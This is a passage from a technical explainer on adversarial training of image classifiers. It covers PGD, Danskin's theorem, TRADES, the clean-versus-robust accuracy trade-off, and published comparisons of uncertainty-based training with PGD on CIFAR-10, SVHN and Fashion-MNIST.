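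The bound holds only if the search finds the true maximum, which nobody can confirm for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The searches ended at many different points, with roughly the distances and right angles between them that random points would have, but the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjecture from this that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD. Their CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy later fell by only 3 points under AutoAttack, which fits the conjecture. Restarts still helped a little on handwritten digits, where one 40-step search left 93.2% of predictions correct and twenty 100-step searches left 89.3%. Mądry and colleagues also concede that isolated points with much higher loss could exist where gradient methods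 rarely find them.

### Danskin's theorem

Finding the worst input is half of the problem, since training must then lower the loss there. Holding the perturbed image fixed during the training step seems to leave something out, because the worst perturbation changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967, explains why the omission can be harmless. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image, the inner maximum of the min-max objective. If a single perturbation δ* attains that maximum and the loss is smooth in the weights, then:

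∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

A small change in the weights affects the worst-case loss φ directly, by changing the loss at the worst perturbation δ*, and indirectly, by moving δ*. The indirect effect is zero to first order because δ* already maximizes the loss. The gradient of the loss at δ* with respect to the weights is therefore also the gradient of φ, and a small enough step against it lowers φ.

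In a linear classifier with two inputs, holding the perturbed image fixed during training still gives the exact gradient of the worst logit. Let the logit be w·x, with weights (2, −1), an image (1, 1) from the positive class, and ε = 0.1. The clean logit is 1. The attacker lowers the input with the positive weight and raises the other, which gives (0.9, 1.1) and a logit of 0.7. The formula for the worst logit is w·x − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|). Its derivative with respect to the weights is (1 − 0.1, 1 + 0.1) = (0.9, 1.1), which is the perturbed image itself. Ordinary training on that fixed image uses the same vector.

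UDP has no such justification, because the image with the highest entropy is not generally the one with the highest loss.

### Where the theorem fails for deep networks

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Most contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for any negative input, so the loss has kinks where the gradient jumps. More general versions of the theorem allow kinks, but *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that they still require the inner search to find at least one true maximum. If the search stops at a lower point, the resulting gradient can be zero, so it cannot guide training. PGD finds only approximate maxima, so *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concludes that the theorem does not strictly apply, although training works well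 in practice.

A more serious problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose perturbations A and B both give a loss of 1, and the loss is linear in two weights, with gradient (1, 2) at A and (1, −2) at B. A step of size 0.1 against A's gradient changes the weights by (−0.1, −0.2). The loss at A falls to 0.5, but the loss at B rises to 1.3, so the worst-case loss increases. A smaller step would still increase it, but by less. The average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and a step of the same size against it lowers both losses to 0.9.

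The full theorem allows for tied maxima. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives a version that assumes the loss is convex in the weights. In this version, the worst-case loss has a set of generalised gradients, which consists of the gradients at every tied maximum and all their weighted averages. Some of these may point the wrong way for descent. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary that Mądry and colleagues had relied on, and shows that no learning rate avoids the problem.

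*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes Latorre and colleagues' alternative to PGD training, Danskin's Descent Direction. For each update, the method finds several adversarial examples and looks for the weighted combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. But PGD did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using each batch's statistics. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain this.

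Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with almost equal losses, which is close to the condition under which the single-gradient step can fail. Their evidence supports PGD as an attack but weakens the theoretical case for training on one PGD example at a time. The practical case is stronger, because the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during their training runs and the resulting networks have kept most of their measured robustness under stronger attacks.

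### The accuracy that defenders give up

Mądry and colleagues' wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. They attribute much of the difficulty of adversarial training to limited network capacity. A straight line that separates two sets of points may still cut through the squares of permitted changes around them, so a robust boundary has to bend more. Some of their small networks could learn to classify clean images but predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD.

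Whether the added robustness is worth the lost accuracy on clean images depends on how often attacks occur. The website RobustBench, which ranks published models by robust accuracy, lists an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model at 94.78% on clean images and 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. It lists the model of Mądry and colleagues at 87.14% and 44.04%. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is the better choice once attackers alter more than about 15% of the images. That threshold is lower where a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake, as may be the case in malware detection or face recognition.

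Adversarial training can also do worse than ordinary training on distortions that no attacker chose. In the *RobustBench* software package, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test four models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model scores 74.4%, and the three adversarially trained models score between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an exception, since adversarial training does help on average across many types of corruption. Still, protection against the worst small change does not carry over to every large one.

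The gradients of the clean and adversarial losses can also point in different directions. In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this conflict by multiplying the lengths of the two gradients by one minus the cosine of the angle between them. They prove an upper limit on the conflict that grows with the square of the perturbation radius, and propose adjusting the adversarial gradient whenever the angle is too wide. A ResNet-18 trained with their method scored 86.59% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 82.39% for one trained on the usual weighted average of the losses.

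The robustness results in that paper should be read with caution. Accuracy under PGD fell only from 74.42% to 70.33% when the radius rose from 8/255 to 32/255, and the baseline's accuracy also fell by less than 9 points. Quadrupling the radius should reduce accuracy far more, so the attack was probably too weak to exploit the larger radius. A stronger version of PGD reduced accuracy to 63.01% at 8/255, which is still higher than the best result RobustBench lists for a network of that size, 58.50% with 100 million extra images.

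Researchers still regard the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as unsolved. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the central problem of adversarial training, and *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) notes it before turning to the reliability of model confidence.

### Why some of the cost may be unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no training method can avoid a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature matches the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Many weak features each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a small mean that has the same sign as the label.

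A classifier might have 900 independent weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. Each feature alone predicts the label with only 54% accuracy. Averaging all 900 reduces the standard deviation to 1/30, which puts each class mean three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average then gives the right label 99.87% of the time, so ordinary training favors using it.

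An attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 will move every weak feature against the label. A mean of 0.1 then becomes −0.1, and the classifier that averages these features is right only 0.13% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.2 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

No classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy on this task. An attack on an input from class +1 whose reliable feature is correct makes its weak features look exactly like those of class −1. The attacked input is then indistinguishable from a clean input of class −1 whose reliable feature is wrong, so a classifier that gets one right must get the other wrong. The attacked input is 19 times as common as the clean one (0.95/0.05 = 19), so robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the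 clean error rate. For example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy cannot have more than 19% robust accuracy.

This limit applies to any classifier, including one trained with UDP. Accuracy falls in this example because the classifier gives up features that are useful but easy to manipulate, so PGD moving images too far does not account for all of the lost accuracy. However, the example depends on a radius large enough to make one class's weak features look like the other's, and it does not show how much of the useful information in real photographs is this easy to manipulate. The measured distances between real classes provide separate evidence on that.

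### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues used a simple identity to motivate TRADES in 2019:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of images that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, so a permitted change can make it wrong. The two groups do not overlap, and together they contain every image that an attacker can cause the classifier to get wrong. In the TRADES objective, the ordinary loss stands in for natural error and the disagreement penalty for boundary error.

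An example from the same paper shows how sharply accuracy and robustness can conflict. Points lie evenly along a line, and their classes alternate in bands of width ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every point is within ε of the other class, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, but it has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero and it does better under attack despite having learned nothing.

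The identity makes published results easier to interpret because boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. The table applies this subtraction to RobustBench's CIFAR-10 figures. AutoAttack may miss some adversarial examples, so the boundary errors are lower bounds.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% | 5.22% | 94.78% |
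| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 12.86% | 43.10% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 15.08% | 31.84% |
| RobustBench leader, April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 6.32% | 19.97% |

TRADES has a much lower boundary error than the model of Mądry and colleagues but a slightly higher natural error, which is the expected trade-off. The leading model has less of both, so reducing one kind of error need not increase the other when the network and the training data can also change.

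### How larger models and more data have reduced the cost

The RobustBench leader in April 2026 was still a model from Bartoldson and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It is a WideResNet-94-16, where 94 is the number of layers and 16 is a multiplier for their width. Those dimensions imply about 366 million weights, compared with 46 million for the WideResNet-34-10 in the early TRADES entry. It also trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set.

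Most of the progress before it came from the same two changes. The entries below all use a WideResNet-70-16, which makes the effect of the data easier to see, although other training details also differ.

| Training data | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| With 1 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| With 100 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
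| With 50 million images from better generators | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Image quality appears to matter more than quantity. The 2023 entry used half as many synthetic images as its predecessor, but took them from newer diffusion models (which turn random noise into pictures). Its clean accuracy was 4.51 points higher and its robust accuracy 4.59 points higher.

Larger networks have improved robustness more than clean accuracy. With the same 100 million synthetic images, a ResNet-18 variant reached 87.35% on clean images and 58.50% under attack, while the WideResNet-70-16 reached 88.74% and 66.10%. The returns then diminish, since in the work that used 300 million images, the leading model has over four times as many weights as a WideResNet-82-8 but scored only 0.57 points higher on clean images and 2.12 points higher under attack.

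Changes to the training procedure have brought smaller gains. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights from successive training steps and uses it for the final model. Between two RobustBench entries that differ by this step, it added 0.67 points of clean accuracy and 0.98 points of robust accuracy. Adversarial weight perturbation, from 2020, briefly moves the weights in a direction that raises the adversarial loss, computes the update there, and then removes the shift. This is meant to find weights that stay robust when changed slightly. A WideResNet-34-10 trained this way reached 85.36% clean accuracy and 56.17% robust accuracy, 0.44 and 3.09 points above the original TRADES entry for the same architecture.

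The leader's clean accuracy is only 1.10 points below that of the ordinary model. By the calculation used above, the leader gives more correct answers overall than the ordinary model once attackers alter about 1.5% of the images, compared with 15% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. But the comparison favors adversarial training, because the ordinary model is a much smaller WideResNet-28-10 trained without the 300 million images. An ordinary model with the same resources would probably score higher, so the true gap is probably above 1.10 points.

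Combining networks can recover more clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one without further training, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. The gain is larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. MixedNUTS has 83.08% clean accuracy there, compared with 75.22% for the most robust model, and its robust accuracy is less than a percentage point lower. This suggests that a single robust network still loses a good deal of clean accuracy when there are many similar classes.

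Scaling up alone may not make classifiers fully robust. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves relating robust accuracy to model size, data and image quality, and these level off at about 90%. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on attacked images, because some of the permitted changes left images that no longer matched their original labels. Classifiers shouldn't be expected to recover the original labels of those images.

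RobustBench's rankings also depend on the attacks tried so far. The second-placed model keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is higher than the leader's, but an attack adapted to its unusual design reduced that to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks models by the lower figure.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is a harder test, with 1,000 classes and larger photographs, and researchers usually set the radius at 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 value. In May 2026, the highest robust accuracy in the list that Croce and colleagues maintain was 59.68%, with 78.62% clean accuracy. That model, MIMIR, is a Swin-L transformer with about 197 million weights, and its training method includes learning to fill in hidden parts of images. An earlier Swin-L, from 2023, has 59.56% robust accuracy and 78.92% clean accuracy. On the 5,000 images in the package's evaluation example, the difference in robust accuracy would be six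 images.

Both clean scores exceed the 76.52% of an ordinary ResNet-50 in the same list, but a Swin-L is several times larger. Adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy to 64.02% and raised its robust accuracy from zero to 34.96%. This 12.5-point loss is a fairer measure of how adversarial training affects clean accuracy, because it compares models of the same size. The list does not record the models' training data, which matters because developers often pretrain large Swin networks on far more than ImageNet's usual 1.28 million images.

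### PRBench and average-case robustness

Many systems face random disturbances more often than deliberate attacks, so training them against the worst case may be the wrong goal. *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection with a benchmark called PRBench. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a classifier still answers correctly after a random perturbation within the radius.

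The gap between the two standards can be very large. In the earlier example of a linear score with 3,072 inputs, an attacker could shift the score by about 9.6, whereas uniform random noise at the same radius shifts it with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the right answer leads by 1, the attacker needs roughly a tenth of the radius to change it. Random noise would have to shift the score by ten standard deviations, which in practice never happens.

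PRBench compares 222 trained models covering seven datasets, from handwritten digits to a 50-class part of ImageNet, and ten architectures, from simple convolutional networks to transformers. The 13 training methods fall into four groups:

- ordinary training
- adversarial training, including PGD, TRADES and four variants
- risk-based training, which samples random perturbations and minimises either their average loss or a measure that gives more weight to the highest losses
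- a hybrid that uses PGD to look for an adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples, so that training on it removes as many as possible

PRBench records each model's clean accuracy, robust accuracy under four attacks, two kinds of probabilistic robustness, training time, and the gap between performance on training data and new data.

Adversarial training usually did better than the methods designed for random perturbations, even on probabilistic robustness, with little or no added downside. Training on random perturbations did not protect as well against attacks. If no permitted perturbation changes a classifier's answer, then by definition no random one does either, but a classifier can be right under almost every random perturbation and still fail on the few that an attacker would choose.

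The methods aimed at random perturbations kept higher clean accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test performance. The hybrid combined the advantages of both approaches but took longer to train. The results favour adversarial training when attacks are possible or the type of disturbance is unknown, and the random-perturbation methods when clean accuracy matters most.

None of the 13 methods maximises uncertainty, so PRBench did not test UDP. Unlike the risk-based methods, which sample at random, UDP follows a gradient to a vulnerable direction. The closest method in the benchmark is KL-PGD, which uses the TRADES measure of disagreement to find perturbations and then trains on them with the ordinary loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added KL-PGD to separate the effect of the search from the effect of the training loss, and a comparison of UDP with PGD needs the same separation.

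## What the direct comparisons measured

Manunza's thesis (UTA) and the 2022 preprint by Pagliardini and colleagues (UDP) compare uncertainty-based training directly with standard adversarial training. In both, the uncertainty-based models usually have higher clean accuracy than PGD-trained models. They often do better against small perturbations too, but PGD or TRADES usually does better against larger ones. The attacks in these comparisons all raise the loss, which is the kind of attack the PGD-trained models, but not the UDP-trained models, were trained against.

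### MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the thesis

Manunza trained each model three times and set aside 5,000 images for validation. The models were a LeNet-5, a small convolutional design from the 1990s, for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, both with dropout. The UTA searches estimated entropy from five Monte Carlo dropout passes and ran for 50 steps on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10. The main test used PGD with 50 steps from ten random starting points per image, at the training radius (0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10).

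| Dataset and test | PGD training | UTA training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 97 ± 1% | 98 ± 1% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 89 ± 2% | 86 ± 1% |
| MNIST, PGD with restarts | 75 ± 24% | 68 ± 18% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 82 ± 6% | 88 ± 4% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 54 ± 4% | 50 ± 7% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD with restarts | 49 ± 6% | 46 ± 6% |

The ± figures are confidence intervals over the three runs. Networks with ordinary training scored 99.0% on clean MNIST and 94.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so on CIFAR-10, UTA reduced clean accuracy about half as much as PGD did.

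The MNIST intervals are too wide to rank the two methods under PGD with restarts. The PGD-trained baseline is also weak. It kept 75% accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' network kept 89.3% at the same radius against 100-step PGD with 20 restarts.

On CIFAR-10, UTA's clean accuracy was 6 points higher than PGD's, and its robust accuracy was 3 points lower. If the intervals have the usual 95% level, the clean gap is about 3.6 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) and the robust gap about 1.5 times. With three runs per method, a gap should be nearly three standard errors to be reliable, so the gain in clean accuracy is probably real in this setup, but the loss of robustness is uncertain. Some of the difference could come from the learning rate, which peaked at 0.2 for PGD and 0.1 for UTA.

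### Large radii and a wider network

Manunza also trained LeNet-5 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with radii from 0.1 to 0.6, this time estimating entropy from a single pass. The step size stayed at 0.01, and the number of steps grew with the radius so that every search could reach the full radius. The clean accuracy of the PGD-trained models fell quickly as the training radius grew, and on MNIST it had dropped substantially by 0.3. The UTA models lost much less clean accuracy and kept some robustness to PGD at training radii where the PGD-trained models had lost theirs.

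Part of that contrast comes from the choice of radius. Nobody would choose a radius of 0.5 or above for PGD training, because no classifier can label every image correctly under all the changes it permits. The test attack in this experiment also had no random restarts. Manunza observed throughout the thesis that UTA models did slightly worse when the attack had restarts, so this test probably overstates their robustness.

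A third set of experiments used a Wide ResNet with 40 layers and a width multiplier of 4, combined with a Gaussian-process method for estimating uncertainty. As before, the radius was 8/255, the test was PGD with ten restarts, and the results were averages over three runs. The outcome depended on spectral normalisation, which limits how far each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. With spectral normalisation, PGD training gave somewhat better robustness and UTA gave better clean accuracy, but UTA training was unstable, with sharp, brief drops in both robustness and clean accuracy.

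Without spectral normalisation, UTA trained steadily. The PGD-trained model reached a higher peak robust accuracy than it had with normalisation, but then declined and fell below the UTA model around epoch 60 of 100. Researchers call this decline robust overfitting, in which the network keeps improving on its training perturbations while its robustness on new images gets worse. A common remedy is to keep the weights that performed best on validation images. The comparison at epoch 100 therefore favours UTA more than a comparison of each method's best weights would.

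### CIFAR-10 and SVHN without data augmentation

Pagliardini and colleagues used a stronger test, AutoAttack, and tried many training settings for each method. They trained ResNet-18s for 60 epochs on CIFAR-10 and used the same network for SVHN, a set of small colour photographs of house numbers. They trained every model on ℓ∞ perturbations, with radii from 0.01 to 0.08, step sizes from 0.001 to 0.012 and 10 to 40 search steps. They tested the models at ℓ∞ radii of 0.01 and 0.03 (close to the usual 8/255) and at ℓ2 radii of 0.5 and 1.0.

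For each method, the paper reports the settings with the highest average robust accuracy over the two ℓ∞ test radii. The ± figures below are standard deviations over several runs. UDP-PGD trains only on perturbed images, while UDPR also trains on clean ones.

| Dataset | Method (training radius) | ℓ∞ 0.01 | ℓ∞ 0.03 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES (0.03) | 61.8 ± 0.8 | 31.0 ± 0.3 | 46.9 ± 1.2 | 18.3 ± 0.7 |
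| CIFAR-10 | PGD (0.02) | 62.7 ± 0.5 | 31.2 ± 0.3 | 47.4 ± 0.6 | 17.9 ± 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | UDPR (0.05) | 64.9 ± 0.4 | 31.1 ± 0.3 | 50.2 ± 0.5 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | UDP-PGD (0.06) | 64.2 ± 0.4 | 33.4 ± 0.3 | 50.1 ± 1.8 | 19.5 ± 1.4 |
| SVHN | TRADES (0.05) | 72.9 ± 1.5 | 44.6 ± 1.6 | 37.7 ± 2.5 | 6.7 ± 0.8 |
| SVHN | PGD (0.04) | 75.7 ± 0.2 | 43.3 ± 0.4 | 30.5 ± 1.0 | 5.5 ± 0.1 |
| SVHN | UDPR (0.05) | 79.7 ± 0.1 | 40.3 ± 1.4 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 6.1 ± 0.8 |
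| SVHN | UDP-PGD (0.04) | 79.3 ± 0.1 | 39.7 ± 0.7 | 33.4 ± 0.6 | 5.8 ± 0.6 |

UDP's best results are on CIFAR-10. UDP-PGD leads PGD there by 1.5 points at radius 0.01 and 2.2 points at 0.03, both more than the spread between runs, and a UDP variant has the highest figure in every column. On SVHN, UDP-PGD leads PGD by 3.6 points at 0.01 but trails it by 3.6 points at 0.03. TRADES has the highest SVHN accuracy at 0.03 and at both ℓ2 radii.

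A second selection picks models by their trade-off score, the average of clean and robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Method (training radius) | ℓ∞ 0.01 | ℓ∞ 0.03 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES (0.02) | 71.3 ± 0.4 | 54.9 ± 0.4 | 63.4 ± 0.8 | 47.6 ± 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD (0.01) | 72.7 ± 0.4 | 52.6 ± 0.2 | 64.4 ± 0.3 | 47.7 ± 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | UDPR (0.05) | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 55.4 ± 0.2 | 65.0 ± 0.1 | 49.4 ± 0.3 |
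| CIFAR-10 | UDP-PGD (0.04) | 73.1 ± 0.6 | 55.7 ± 0.8 | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 48.9 ± 0.3 |
| SVHN | TRADES (0.05) | 79.4 ± 1.2 | 65.2 ± 0.3 | 61.8 ± 0.8 | 46.3 ± 0.1 |
| SVHN | PGD (0.02) | 85.6 ± 0.3 | 64.6 ± 0.3 | 61.9 ± 0.2 | 48.9 ± 0.1 |
| SVHN | UDPR (0.05) | 86.4 ± 0.0 | 67.1 ± 0.4 | 63.8 ± 0.7 | 49.6 ± 0.2 |
| SVHN | UDP-PGD (0.04) | 86.5 ± 0.1 | 66.7 ± 0.4 | 63.6 ± 0.2 | 49.8 ± 0.2 |

A version of UDP ranks first by this score in all eight columns, beating the better of PGD and TRADES by 0.4 to 1.9 points. The smallest leads, on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, are within the variation between runs.

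The paper does not list clean accuracy for these models, but where both selections gave the same model, we can calculate it by doubling the trade-off score and subtracting the robust accuracy. This gives about 79.7% for UDPR on CIFAR-10 in every column. On SVHN, it gives about 93.7% for UDP-PGD and 85.9% for TRADES. TRADES is therefore almost 8 points lower in clean accuracy on SVHN but 4.9 points higher in robust accuracy at radius 0.03, which explains why it ranks first by robust accuracy and behind UDP-PGD by trade-off score.

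The models in the two tables also differ in training radius. On CIFAR-10, for example, the PGD row is for a model trained at radius 0.02 in the first table and another trained at 0.01 in the second, so the two rows cannot be read as results for a single model.

### CIFAR-10 with data augmentation

The next comparison is closer to normal CIFAR-10 training because it uses data augmentation. Pagliardini and colleagues again searched training radii from 0.01 to 0.08 and chose one model per method by its average ℓ∞ robust accuracy. They report no intervals and no result for TRADES.

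| Method (training radius) | Clean | ℓ∞ 0.01 | ℓ∞ 0.03 | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (0.03) | 83.8 | 72.9 | 47.6 | 58.5 | 25.5 |
| UDPR (0.05) | 83.4 | 74.1 | 45.3 | 58.5 | 25.5 |
| UDP-PGD (0.08) | 87.5 | 76.9 | 37.1 | 59.5 | 21.4 |

Without augmentation, UDP-PGD leads PGD by 2.2 points at radius 0.03. With augmentation, it trails by 10.5 points at that radius but leads by 4 points at radius 0.01, and its clean accuracy is 3.7 points higher. UDPR is much closer to PGD on every measure. PGD and UDPR have identical figures at both ℓ2 radii, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

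Augmentation added 16.4 points to PGD's accuracy at radius 0.03 and 14.2 points to UDPR's, but only 3.7 points to UDP-PGD's. Without augmentation, a PGD-trained network may overfit to its training perturbations, as the Wide ResNet in Manunza's thesis appeared to do. UDP may overfit less, in which case augmentation would help it less. But the selected training radii also changed, from 0.02 to 0.03 for PGD and from 0.06 to 0.08 for UDP-PGD, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of augmentation.

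Poor selection among the UDP-PGD models does not explain the deficit at 0.03. On the paper's selection criterion, the average of the two ℓ∞ results, PGD scores 60.3, UDPR 59.7 and UDP-PGD 57.0. No UDP-PGD model in the search averaged higher than 57.0, so one that matched PGD's 47.6% at radius 0.03 could have scored at most 66.4% at radius 0.01, well below PGD. However, UDP-PGD's chosen radius of 0.08 was the largest that Pagliardini and colleagues tried, so a larger one might have done better.

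These figures are also relevant to the claim that UDP increases the margin. If the model classifies an image correctly under attack at radius 0.01 but not at 0.03, the image's distance to the decision boundary is between those two values. Subtracting neighbouring columns therefore gives the share of test images whose measured ℓ∞ margin lies between the two radii.

| Method | Wrong when clean | Margin below 0.01 | Margin from 0.01 to 0.03 | Margin above 0.03 |
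|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 16.2% | 10.9% | 25.3% | 47.6% |
| UDPR | 16.6% | 9.3% | 28.8% | 45.3% |
| UDP-PGD | 12.5% | 10.6% | 39.8% | 37.1% |

On CIFAR-10, UDP-PGD training gives more images a margin above 0.01 than PGD training does (76.9% against 72.9%). Almost all of this advantage comes from making fewer mistakes on clean images, because the share of correctly classified images within 0.01 of a decision boundary is nearly the same for both methods. PGD training gives more images a margin above 0.03, even though UDP-PGD's search could move pixels by up to 0.08. UDP-PGD still enlarges margins compared with ordinary training, which leaves almost no images with a margin above 0.03.

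### What the trade-off score assumes

The trade-off score weights clean and robust accuracy equally. With augmentation, uncertainty-based training scores higher than standard adversarial training at one ℓ∞ radius and lower at the other.

| Method | Average with ℓ∞ 0.01 | Average with ℓ∞ 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 78.35 | 65.7 |
| UDPR | 78.75 | 64.35 |
| UDP-PGD | 82.2 | 62.3 |

Weighting clean and attacked accuracy equally amounts to assuming that attackers alter half of the images and that every error does the same harm. If attackers alter a share q of the images at radius 0.03, overall accuracy is 87.5(1 − q) + 37.1q for UDP-PGD and 83.8(1 − q) + 47.6q for PGD. UDP-PGD is therefore more accurate overall when q is below about 26%, and PGD is more accurate above that. At radius 0.01, UDP-PGD is more accurate on both clean and attacked images, so its overall accuracy is higher under any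 weighting.

The same calculation for the thesis's CIFAR-10 models gives a break-even point of 67%, because UTA gained 6 points of clean accuracy and lost 3 points of robust accuracy. The difference between 26% and 67% shows how much the choice of method depends on the experiment. The 67% figure is very uncertain because the gap in robust accuracy is uncertain.

The average of clean and robust accuracy also favours clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is clean accuracy minus boundary error, so the average equals clean accuracy minus half the boundary error. A mistake on a clean image therefore lowers the average twice as much as a correct answer that an attacker can overturn. This weighting is reasonable for a photo-sorting program, but much less so for a malware filter.

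### Fashion-MNIST and the choice of norm

For Fashion-MNIST, Pagliardini and colleagues trained a LeNet with about 62,000 weights for 100 epochs, using three random seeds, and again tested it with AutoAttack. They chose each method's settings by average accuracy over ℓ∞ radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Method (training radius) | Clean | ℓ∞ 0.05 | ℓ∞ 0.1 | ℓ∞ 0.2 | ℓ2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
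| PGD (0.2) | 78.9 | 73.9 | 69.3 | 58.3 | 2.8 |
| TRADES (0.2) | 82.1 | 77.1 | 70.6 | 55.1 | 5.6 |
| UDPR (0.5) | 84.8 | 72.5 | 60.9 | 40.0 | 34.1 |
| UDP-PGD (0.5) | 82.3 | 74.9 | 66.8 | 49.6 | 27.5 |

Under ℓ∞ attacks, PGD (loss-based search) and TRADES (disagreement-based search) both do better than UDP at radii 0.1 and 0.2. TRADES also leads at 0.05, with almost the same clean accuracy as UDP-PGD. Under ℓ2 attacks, the order reverses, with UDPR keeping 34.1% accuracy and PGD only 2.8%.

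Unless the ℓ∞ tests missed many adversarial examples, the ℓ2 attacks on the PGD-trained model must have succeeded on most images by changing at least one pixel by more than 0.2, because the model keeps 58.3% accuracy when every pixel can change by up to 0.2. An ℓ2 budget of 1.5 allows larger changes to a few pixels, such as changing nine pixels by 0.5 each. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a Fashion-MNIST image, the same budget changes each pixel by only about 0.054, and the model has 73.9% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05.

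The selected PGD model never trained on a pixel change above 0.2, while the UDP models could train on changes of up to 0.5. UDP's advantage under ℓ2 attacks may come from that larger radius, which UDP tolerates and PGD does not. The advantage is still useful in practice if only UDP can train at 0.5. But all the models trained on ℓ∞ perturbations, and someone who expected ℓ2 attacks would normally train PGD on ℓ2 perturbations instead. The paper does not include such a model, so its result does not show that UDP is the best defence against ℓ2 attacks.

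The trade-off scores for Fashion-MNIST follow the same pattern. Pagliardini and colleagues selected a UDP-PGD model trained at radius 0.3, with 84.2% clean accuracy, and kept the same models as before for the other methods.

| Method (training radius) | ℓ∞ 0.05 | ℓ∞ 0.1 | ℓ∞ 0.2 | ℓ2 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (0.2) | 75.5 | 73.5 | 67.9 | 40.2 |
| TRADES (0.2) | 79.7 | 76.5 | 68.7 | 44.0 |
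| UDPR (0.5) | 78.6 | 72.8 | 62.3 | 59.4 |
| UDP-PGD (0.3) | 80.2 | 75.6 | 65.4 | 53.7 |

UDP-PGD is half a point ahead of TRADES at the smallest ℓ∞ radius and behind it at the other two. PGD's published scores are 0.6 to 0.9 points below the averages of its clean and robust figures. Correcting them would bring PGD level with TRADES at radius 0.2 but would not put it first anywhere else.

At the largest ℓ∞ test radius, UDP-PGD or UTA scores lower than PGD in five of the six comparisons: SVHN, augmented CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and both datasets in the thesis, although the thesis gaps are within the noise. The exception is CIFAR-10 without augmentation. At the smallest ℓ∞ radius in the 2022 paper, UDP-PGD scores higher than PGD on every dataset.

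### Clean accuracy at the same training radius

The paper also plots clean accuracy against training radius for Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Pagliardini and colleagues report that UDP consistently had higher clean accuracy than PGD and TRADES across training radii. This agrees with the thesis and is the most repeatable finding in the two works.

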